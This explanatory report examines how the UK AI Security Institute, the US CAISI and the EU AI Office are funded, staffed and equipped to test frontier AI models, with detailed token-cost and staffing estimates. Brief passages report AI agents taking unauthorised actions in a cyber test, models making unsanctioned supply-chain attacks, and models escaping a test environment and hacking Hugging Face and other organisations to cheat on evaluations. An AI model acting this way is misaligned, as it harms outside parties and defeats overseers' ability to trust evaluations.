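# How governments decide how much AI safety research and evaluation capacity to fund

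## Who tests AI systems for governments and how their budgets are decided

Several governments now employ scientists to test advanced AI systems and study how to make them safer. The bodies that do this work include the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Office of the European Commission. All three are publicly funded, so in every budget round a finance ministry or legislature has to decide how much money or how many posts each one gets.

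The number is hard to pick because the work changes within months, while budgets run for a year at least. The British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of the hacking tasks which leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, by AISI's measurements, with most of the newest models well above even that trend. Doubling every five months works out at roughly a fivefold rise in one budget year. Over a four-year settlement it would be a factor of nearly 800, which is mainly a reason not to extrapolate it that far. (Task length is not the same thing as cost, either, though longer tasks do take longer to design, run and mark.)

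Some work also arises too unexpectedly to be included in a budget drawn up the year before. During a routine cyber test in 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself with software tools) took actions its testers had not authorised. The AI Security Institute published an incident report and, on 1 October, an account of how it had changed the security of its evaluations and what remained to be done.

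### What the testers do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers generally charge by the token, so the number of tokens a test uses is a fair guide to its cost. An agent working for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

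An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, used to inform a decision about risk. The AI Security Institute tests capability by measuring how long a hacking task a model can finish. It tested tendencies by putting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into simulations and watching for unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on). The model made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

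Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix faults or hold the release back. It depends on the developer handing the model over. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, reports that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Testing after release can be simpler, because if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can download and test it without asking.

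Evaluations measure risks, while safety research looks for ways to reduce them, for instance by making models behave as intended more reliably or by designing controls that would work even when they don't. The AI Security Institute does both, and has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The two overlap in practice because developing new tests is itself research. The difference affects budgets mostly through timing, since an evaluation has to meet a release date while a research grant can usually wait a year, although the effects of the delay are harder to see.

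### Three institutions and their powers

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and presented it to the public in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 the department's secretary of state changed the institute's name to AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better matched a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

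AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. AISI's access to unreleased models therefore depends on voluntary agreements, largely with American companies, and to some extent on the goodwill of the US government. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI pending a US review. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan confirmed the following month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but warned against assuming that such arrangements are permanent when the technology belongs to someone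 else. A finance ministry can fund staff and computers, but these are of little use for pre-deployment testing if AISI cannot get the models.

The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 as part of a move away from the word "safety", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 then told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while keeping the old legal definition, as Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) reported. CAISI has therefore become CAISSI. The bills and most of the budget figures of 2026 predate this change and use the name CAISI.

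The centre's list of tasks is long. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes:

- unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons
- assessments of adversaries' systems, including the search for hidden backdoors
- guidelines and voluntary standards for industry
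- coordination with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies
- representation of American interests abroad

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, points out that Congress has not written these responsibilities into law and that neither federal officials nor developers have to heed the centre's findings. It also reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. That autumn, CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre still released a draft for public comment on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help that a person gets from an AI system.

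American testing is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. A bill introduced in November would make reviews compulsory.

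The AI Office is a different sort of body because it enforces a law. The Commission created it in 2024 within its own administration to carry out much of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for AI safety; the others cover areas such as robotics, health and innovation policy. Since 2 August 2026 the office has held powers over developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers by severity. The office can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can also order corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or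 €15 million, whichever is higher.

So a refusal that would end a British or American test can cost a developer a great deal in Europe. But having legal powers does not guarantee enough staff to use them. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the staff count that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament in 2026, before the new powers took effect. The table shows this count with the nearest British and American equivalents.

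| Body | Can it compel developers? | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | More than 100 technical staff (2025/26) | £66 million (2025/26) |
| CAISI | No | Less than a third of AISI's (2026) | About $15 million (2026) |
| AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit (2026) | Part of the Commission's budget |

These figures are not fully comparable. AISI's staff count, from its own website, leaves out policy and operations teams. Its budget comes from DSIT (2025). The CAISI row follows Transformer, which counted a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation and put it at about eight times. The loan accounts for most of the difference between the two ratios.

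### How each budget comes about

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury holds a spending review that fixes each department's total budget for several years, and each department then divides its total among the bodies it funds. In October 2025, when AISI was still part of DSIT, the department published how it would divide £58.5 billion of research money over the four years to 2029/30. AISI's share was £60 million a year, about 0.4% of the total. The total also funded the research councils, the space agency and the weather service, so giving AISI more would have left less for them.

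The chancellor can add to the plan at the annual Budget. John Healey did so in October 2026, giving AISI an extra £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Parliament then approves the money year by year. Only ministers may propose public spending, so members of Parliament who think the figure is too low cannot raise it by amendment and have to persuade the government instead. The later years of such a plan are also less certain than they look. DSIT asked readers to treat its figures as a guide, and kept the right to move money between years, reallocate underspends and take money away from investments that were not delivering what it expected.

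The American process involves several separate decisions, whereas a British government can settle a budget largely by itself. Agencies send their bids to the White House budget office, and early in the year the president sends Congress a request for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. Congress may ignore the request. An authorisation is a law that permits spending on a purpose, often up to a stated ceiling, but the money comes from a separate law called an appropriation, normally for one year. If Congress has not passed the appropriation by 1 October, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps spending near the old level, and a body that had planned to grow has to wait.

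CAISI has had an appropriation but no authorising law of its own. A loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology brings its total this year above $10 million. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would authorise CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill sets a figure of $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted considerably more, but Transformer found that a procedural rule barred them from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for CAISI. The figure therefore reflects that ceiling rather than an estimate of what CAISI's tasks cost. Even if the bill became law, appropriators would still decide how much money CAISI received.

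In the European Union, the number of approved staff posts is often a tighter limit than money. The multiannual financial framework, a seven-year agreement currently covering 2021 to 2027, sets ceilings for broad categories of spending, including the EU's own administration. It requires the unanimous agreement of the member states and the consent of the European Parliament. Within those ceilings, the Parliament and the member governments adopt a budget each year based on a proposal from the Commission. The budget includes a table of the permanent and temporary posts that each institution may fill, and the Commission divides its posts among its departments.

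The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. To grow, it needs the Commission to move posts from elsewhere, or it needs contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. Its tasks can grow faster than its staff. Christoph noted in May 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act then under negotiation, would make the office the only supervisor of AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms.

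### Three meanings of "minimum"

People who argue over these budgets often say that a testing body needs some minimum. They can mean quite different things by it.

The technical minimum is the least effort at which an evaluation still gives a reliable answer, and it depends on the test, not the budget. If an agent misbehaves in one attempt out of a hundred, a government that funds only ten attempts will miss the fault about nine times in ten. It takes around 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The effort needed also varies from test to test, which is why the AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough.

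The mandate minimum is the smallest budget with which a body can carry out its assigned tasks, so a government can lower it by removing tasks. Christoph cites an estimate of this kind from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Because the recommendation sets a date, it also serves as a target.

A floor is a minimum level of spending, staff or output set by someone with authority, and it may be well below what the tasks require. Senate appropriators sought something close to a floor for CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, in November 2026, when they asked for staffing protections as well as more money, MeriTalk reported. The $20 million in the CAISI bill, by contrast, is a ceiling, so Congress could appropriate half of it, or nothing, without breaking a commitment.

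A body whose budget falls short of its mandate minimum can run fewer evaluations properly and leave some of its tasks undone, or it can keep running the full list with fewer attempts per test and less time on each model. In the second case, individual results eventually drop below the technical minimum while reports still come out on schedule, and the two responses may be hard to tell apart from outside.

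## What evaluation capacity consists of and when it is too small

A reliable test needs computing power, access to the model, a secure place to run it, a set of tasks with the software to run them, and people who can combine all of these. An extra £10 million from a finance ministry would buy some of these within days but might not buy others at all.

Computing power is the fastest part of capacity to obtain, because a testing body can pay a developer's standard price per token and start the same day. It can rarely buy model access. AISI tested two pre-release versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to provide them. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated computer networks, so a tester with only the older one would have reported a less capable model. The AI Office also had to rely on developers' goodwill until its powers took effect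 in August 2026. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency before then.

Secure facilities take longer. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Both companies have far more money than any government tester. A ministry can buy isolated hardware fairly quickly, but it also needs people who can design the isolation, so building secure facilities partly depends on hiring. AISI employs its own security engineers for this.

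Testing software stays useful for a long time and can be free. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and began releasing more of its research software in June 2026. But test tasks become less useful over time, because models eventually solve nearly all of them or the tasks become public and end up in training data. Borrowed tests also need careful handling, because small changes in method can change the results a great deal. The AI Security Institute explained that governments knew this from earlier exercises when they tested agents jointly.

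Staff usually take the longest to acquire. But computing power has been studied the most carefully, and it offers the clearest example of how a test can be too small.

### How the token budget changes the result

Testers normally limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, which keeps costs down and results comparable. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered, because most models got stuck well before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on work with the testing company Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed.

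A later, larger study examined test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task rather than during training, across 12 models and seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). AISI summarised the study in *More compute, more capability* in July 2026, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

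In the main experiment, three generations of Anthropic models and three of OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted 398 tasks from five benchmarks. Each model tried each task ten times, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. In five of the ten runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct. The researchers raised the token limits to between 5 and 30 million per run, replaced a model's earlier work with a summary when it grew too long for the context window, and allowed up to 999 answers per run.

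| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
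| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale. Gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve tasks. The software gains are small compared with the rise of about 25% that AISI's summary gives for the same two benchmarks. The summary's figure compares 1 million tokens with 10 million, whereas many testers of software skills already allow several million.

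On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. This plateau applies to a single long run, so it does not show that medical tests can stay cheap. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten short runs and counted the best, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. They also could not rule out that the models lacked the knowledge, or that the AI system marking the answers could not recognise better ones.

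The two cybersecurity benchmarks matter most for a security institute. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Ten models attempted these with up to 50 million tokens per run. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

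AISI also converted its capture-the-flag results into 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. A government that saw only the results from the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

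The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, presumably the basis of the five-month figure Narayan gave Parliament, came from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger token budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. I would be wary of planning funding around either range, since both describe a single year and one kind of task.

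### From task length to tokens

Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI has estimated how many more. It took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an American research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and found for each one the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded. The results follow a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^α, with α between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

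The constant c sets the overall level. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α = 1 and about 1.6 times as many if α = 0.7.

AISI adds that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. These figures are hard to reconcile with the exponent. For a 40-hour week, the formula gives 13 to 40 times as many tokens as for an hour. If the hour-long task needs 3 million, the week-long one needs 40 to 120 million. Starting from The Last Ones, at 30 million tokens for 20 hours, the formula gives 50 to 60 million for 40 hours, which is also well below billions.

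Still, the higher figure may be more prudent for a budget. The fitted line describes the cheapest success observed, individual tasks lie well above and below it, and a tester doesn't know in advance which run will be cheap. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

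### What this costs

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run in the March study cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A run that used its whole allowance therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. Suppose that a testing body has 100 tasks and runs each one five times, as AISI did. The bill is

tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

and at $1.20 per million tokens it comes to:

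| | Hour-long tasks | Week-long tasks, low estimate | Week-long tasks, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit per run | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Cost per run | $12 | $120 | $1,200 |
| One model (500 runs) | $6,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Twenty models | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million |

These sums are calculated as if every run uses its full allowance. Many runs will use less, because a run can stop once the model has solved the task. But the price is from early 2026, and the newest flagship models may cost more per token.

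The computing needed to test twenty models on hour-long tasks costs less than one senior researcher. Correcting the misleading 2-hour horizon was also inexpensive, since five attempts at each of 71 tasks, at $60 a run, come to about $21,000 per model. On the high estimate, however, testing twenty models on week-long tasks would cost more than CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million, before paying anyone to write the tasks.

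Testing for rare misbehaviour multiplies the cost again. Catching a one-in-a-hundred fault takes about 300 attempts, which for one model in one week-long scenario would cost $36,000 on the low estimate and $360,000 on the high one.

Falling token prices will help, though perhaps less than expected. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. By the power law, a test at the limit of what models can do then needs 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens, so prices would have to fall by the same factor each year to keep the cost constant. If task length doubled every 50 days, prices would have to fall about 35-fold a year, even with the lower exponent.

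A testing body also has to examine new models at their launch price, so it gains little when last year's capabilities become cheap. It does gain when models become more efficient. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve on four of the six benchmarks where they checked this. But attackers also benefit from cheaper tokens. AISI points out that capabilities that are prohibitively expensive today may become affordable to more people. A test meant to cover those people has to allow the model at least as many tokens as they could afford.

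### When a budget is large enough to be informative

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which are technical minimums in the sense used earlier. The idea is to raise the token limit until further increases no longer help the model complete harder tasks. A failure at that point probably reflects the model's ability. If the test stops earlier, the result is only a lower bound, and readers of the report can't tell whether the model is weak or the test ended too soon.

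McFadyen and colleagues use a simple check for whether scores are still rising. They compare the score at the token limit B with the score at half that limit:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

The gain per tenfold increase in tokens is g, and growth counts as weak if g is below 1 percentage point. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million. Then g is 2 divided by 0.30 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or nearly 7 points, and the budget is too small. By this check, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, so even this study did not find the minimum sufficient budget for one of the tests that matter most to a security institute.

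Performance may not always plateau as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. All of them kept improving, but more and more slowly, and past a certain point starting a fresh attempt improved results more than continuing the old one. In AISI's March results, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size required about twice as much extra budget as the last. A tester who finds no plateau needs another reason to stop, and a sensible one would be that no plausible further gain could change the decision the test is for.

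The right budget also depends on whom the government is worried about. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and then rises again as runs continue with approaches that won't work. The lowest point helps estimate what a criminal with limited funds could do, but a hostile state might spend far more.

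Spending more on a test does not always improve the results. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents did better on an offensive hacking benchmark as their token budgets rose. On a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. Giving every test 50 million tokens would therefore waste money on some tests and still be too little for others.

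A finance ministry might reasonably argue that this expense is temporary, because cheap runs may one day predict the results of expensive ones. AISI is trying to develop such forecasts, and the early evidence is mixed. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models tried to forecast the rest of a research agent's run from its first 5 to 20%. None did better than assuming that the agent's best score so far would never improve. But a forecaster given several runs of each task together could rank the tasks by how much room for improvement they had, and its ranking got better as the number of runs rose from two to eight.

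That would already save money, since a testing body could run every task on a small budget and reserve large budgets for the tasks where they matter. It would still need the large runs, because a model scores zero on a capture-the-flag task until it solves it, so early results give little indication of the late successes that worry AISI. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so testers would have to check the forecasts against large runs for each new generation.

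### Why hiring is the harder limit

The AI Office had trouble filling its most important technical posts well before its new powers took effect. It opened in June 2024 without a head of its safety unit and appointed one only in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). It still had no lead scientific adviser at that point. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had advertised the job about a year earlier.

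Pay is the obvious explanation for the difficulty of hiring technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job postings, taxed very lightly. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn over $1 million. AISI pays more than the AI Office but far less than that. An AISI advert reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists a top package of £145,000, or about $195,000. More than half of this is a technical talent allowance, paid on top of a £68,770 base salary, and the post is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff.

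Yet AISI had about 250 employees by August 2025, some 90 of them technical, less than two years after it opened. Transformer found several differences besides pay. AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, while the Commission requires EU citizenship and feels some pressure to balance its 27 member states. Commission hiring takes months, during which candidates accept other offers. AISI's founders deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. (It has restrictions of its own: the post with the £145,000 package requires a security clearance, and so at least two years' residence in the UK.)

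The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to higher pay, because AISI also started with more than twice the AI Office's funding. It does suggest that a government can build a large team without matching company salaries. The AI Office has also recruited people from Google, the University of Oxford and AISI, but at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. When governments recruit from the same small group of specialists, higher pay at one partly draws staff away from the others.

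Budget uncertainty and hiring rules may well cause the EU's AI Office to lose engineers with other offers in its next round of recruitment. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces about 40 contract posts during 2027, for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technical specialists. The initial contracts last one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. Candidates must be EU citizens and pass the EU's standard selection tests. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the seven-year budget that follows.

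These posts are for the office's safety and compliance units, which together employed 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200.

Extra money could pay for more posts, longer contracts and, where the rules allow, allowances like AISI's, but it can't by itself change a citizenship requirement or shorten a selection procedure. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain similarly thought that the office needed competitive pay, secure contracts and a willingness to change how it is run, as well as adequate resources. Hiring outside evaluators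 would avoid some of the rules, but Christoph describes the supply of people qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own team.

Funding does even less to prevent turnover among leaders. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

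### Whether AI agents reduce the staff needed

AI systems already do a good deal of evaluation work. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a small OpenAI model marked the answers on two of the benchmarks and ordinary software marked the others. Another AI judge stopped runs in which a model kept giving the same answer. A person who spent ten minutes reading the record of each run in the main experiment would have needed more than two years.

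Someone needs to read those records, or at least have a trustworthy way to search them. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post on AISI's methods, explains that a pass rate shows what a model achieved but not how. Two models with the same score may have quite different safety properties. AI tools can read thousands of transcripts, but staff then have to check the tools' work. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their AI judge may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others. A government that used a company's agent to examine that company's model would want some assurance that the two don't share blind spots.

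Agents also depend on people who understand the subject. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes an astronomy task, estimating redshift (how far the light of distant objects has shifted towards red). Agents given no extra information about the task scored worse with more time, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents given some information scored better with more time. With a full protocol, they matched the reference result however long they had, so on this task an expert's instructions helped more than any number of extra tokens.

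So agents probably reduce the staff time needed for each evaluation, especially for running and marking it. It is less clear that they reduce the number of staff needed, because a testing body could use the time saved to run more tests, and one that already leaves some of its tasks undone would have good reason to. Staff still have to choose what to test, secure the test environment and judge whether a result can be trusted, and this work requires the same specialists that the AI Office has found hard to hire.

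## Estimating the budget from a list of tasks

A government can estimate the minimum budget a testing body needs to fulfil its mandate by costing each of its tasks. An analyst lists the tasks, estimates how many people each one needs, and multiplies by the cost of employing them. The analyst then adds the cost of managers, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing. The total is only as accurate as the staffing estimates, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with a negotiated figure.

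The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published an estimate of this kind for CAISI in 2026. It concluded that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it in this area, compared with the about $15 million it had. A reduced version of the work would cost $26 million.

### From tasks to posts

The institute took its list of tasks from two mid-2025 documents, the administration's AI Action Plan and the announcement in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, shifted the centre's focus towards national security and foreign AI. It sorted the tasks into four workstreams: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the field and running the evaluations, and sharing the findings with industry and other countries. It estimated how many people these would need by speaking to members of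 leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in comparable bodies, including AISI.

Each post costs about $350,000 a year in this model. The institute multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8, which is roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. The salary happens to match the £145,000 package in AISI's job advert. The institute applied the same rate to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, some of whom CAISI would have to pay above the scale.

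The institute then added support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overhead. Contracts and grants add another 10% of the result, and computing 8%. So the total depends almost entirely on the staff:

total = staff cost × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ 1.3 × staff cost

Suppose CAISI needs six specialists to search foreign models for hidden backdoors, and one person to support them. Those seven posts cost about $2.5 million. Overhead, contracts and computing bring the total cost of the task to $3.2 million.

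### Rebuilding the $84 million

The institute gives the cost of the four workstreams, the percentages and the total. The other figures in this table are calculated from these, at $351,000 per post.

| Line | Cost | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
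| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and support | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Overhead | $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | |
| Computing | $5.7 million | |
| Total | $84.0 million | 184 |

The fifth line doesn't quite match the institute's description. The four workstreams come to $52.0 million, or 148 posts. With one support worker for every six to ten posts, CAISI would need 15 to 25 more people, not 36, and the total would be $74–79 million. Leadership may explain the difference if the institute counted it separately from support. A budget official could trace the unexplained $5–10 million in the institute's published spreadsheet of each cost. The gap is too small to change the argument, but it is between a third and two-thirds of CAISI's present budget.

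The institute is also inconsistent about whether $84 million is a minimum or a maximum. Its summary calls for "at least $84 million", while its appendix puts the net cost at "up to $84M". The first reading is the natural one for an estimate of the minimum needed to carry out a mandate, but an official who takes the second would treat $84 million as the upper limit in negotiations.

In one simple check, the formula converts CAISI's $15 million into 33 posts, which is consistent with Transformer's report that the centre had less than a third of AISI's staff.

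Nearly half of the workstream money goes on building tests. The institute expects much of this work to come early, because it thinks a finished test can run for many years before needing major updates. Staff could then move to running evaluations or to new priorities. That lifespan seems optimistic for the tests that matter most to a security institute, since a pre-release version of Mythos Preview had already completed both of AISI's simulated networks by spring 2026. If CAISI has to keep replacing its tests, most of those 70 people will have to keep building them, and each new priority will need new posts.

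### What the limited version leaves out

The $26 million version would pay for 57 posts and $1.8 million of computing. It would still cover the core evaluations of new American and foreign models, which test for cyber capabilities, backdoors, Chinese state propaganda and the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. It would also cover writing baseline standards and basic research on how other countries use AI. Industry would have a point of contact and two meetings a year.

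The savings come partly from dropping tasks. A limited CAISI would not run hackathons or work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It could not write AI-specific incident response into industry standards or actively protect American AI companies' intellectual property. It would do almost nothing to help set up a planned centre for banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. It could also do little to advise the intelligence agencies on what to look for in foreign AI projects.

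Other savings come from doing the same work less thoroughly. The equipped version would run a more comprehensive set of evaluations, more often. This difference is harder for a legislator to see than a cancelled hackathon, but it may matter more.

The $26 million is the cost of the smallest centre that the institute thinks would still contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan, not the minimum cost of carrying out CAISI's mandate. The distinction is easy to miss because the White House requested a similar amount, $27 million, for 2027. If Congress granted that request in full, it would fund only the shorter list of tasks, and CAISI would still be responsible for the longer one. The $20 million in the House bill would not cover even the shorter list.

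### If computing costs five or ten times as much

Computing is the least certain item in the estimate. The institute set it at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, so it doesn't depend on the number of models, the length of the tasks or the price of tokens. By the previous section's calculations, $5.7 million would pay for running a set of 100 week-long tasks on about 95 models under the low token estimate, but only nine under the high one. For the limited version, the corresponding numbers are 29 and just under three.

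Here is what happens to the totals if the computing line grows and everything else stays the same:

| Computing line | Equipped: computing | Equipped: total | Limited: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | $5.7 million | $84 million | $26 million |
| Five times as much | $28.5 million | $107 million | $33 million |
| Ten times as much | $57 million | $135 million | $42 million |

Computing's share of the equipped budget rises from 7% to 27% and then 42%. Neither multiple is far-fetched. If CAISI tested twenty models on three such sets of tasks, for cyber, biological and chemical risks, the high estimate of the cost would be $36 million, more than six times the institute's figure. That is probably too high, since tests of biological and chemical knowledge may need far fewer tokens than hacking tests. AISI's findings on task length would also justify the fivefold multiple within about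 a year if token prices did not fall.

The table probably understates the increase in one respect, because more computing produces more transcripts for staff to check. If a fivefold rise in computing also required 10% more staff, the budget would rise by about another $8 million.

Even so, for small changes, staff costs are a larger source of uncertainty than computing. Raising the cost of each post by 10% adds $8.4 million to the budget, which is more than it would grow if the computing line doubled. A 10% rise in staff costs is plausible because the salary in the model is a small fraction of what the leading companies pay.

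Tying the computing budget to staff costs also means that a pay rise increases it even if the tests stay the same. And if AI agents took over some of the work and CAISI needed fewer people, the formula would cut the computing budget even though running the agents would take more computing. A better estimate would multiply the number of models by the tasks per model, repeats per task, tokens per repeat and price per token. CAISI could then recalculate the computing budget each year without reopening the rest.

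### A centre with its own secure computers

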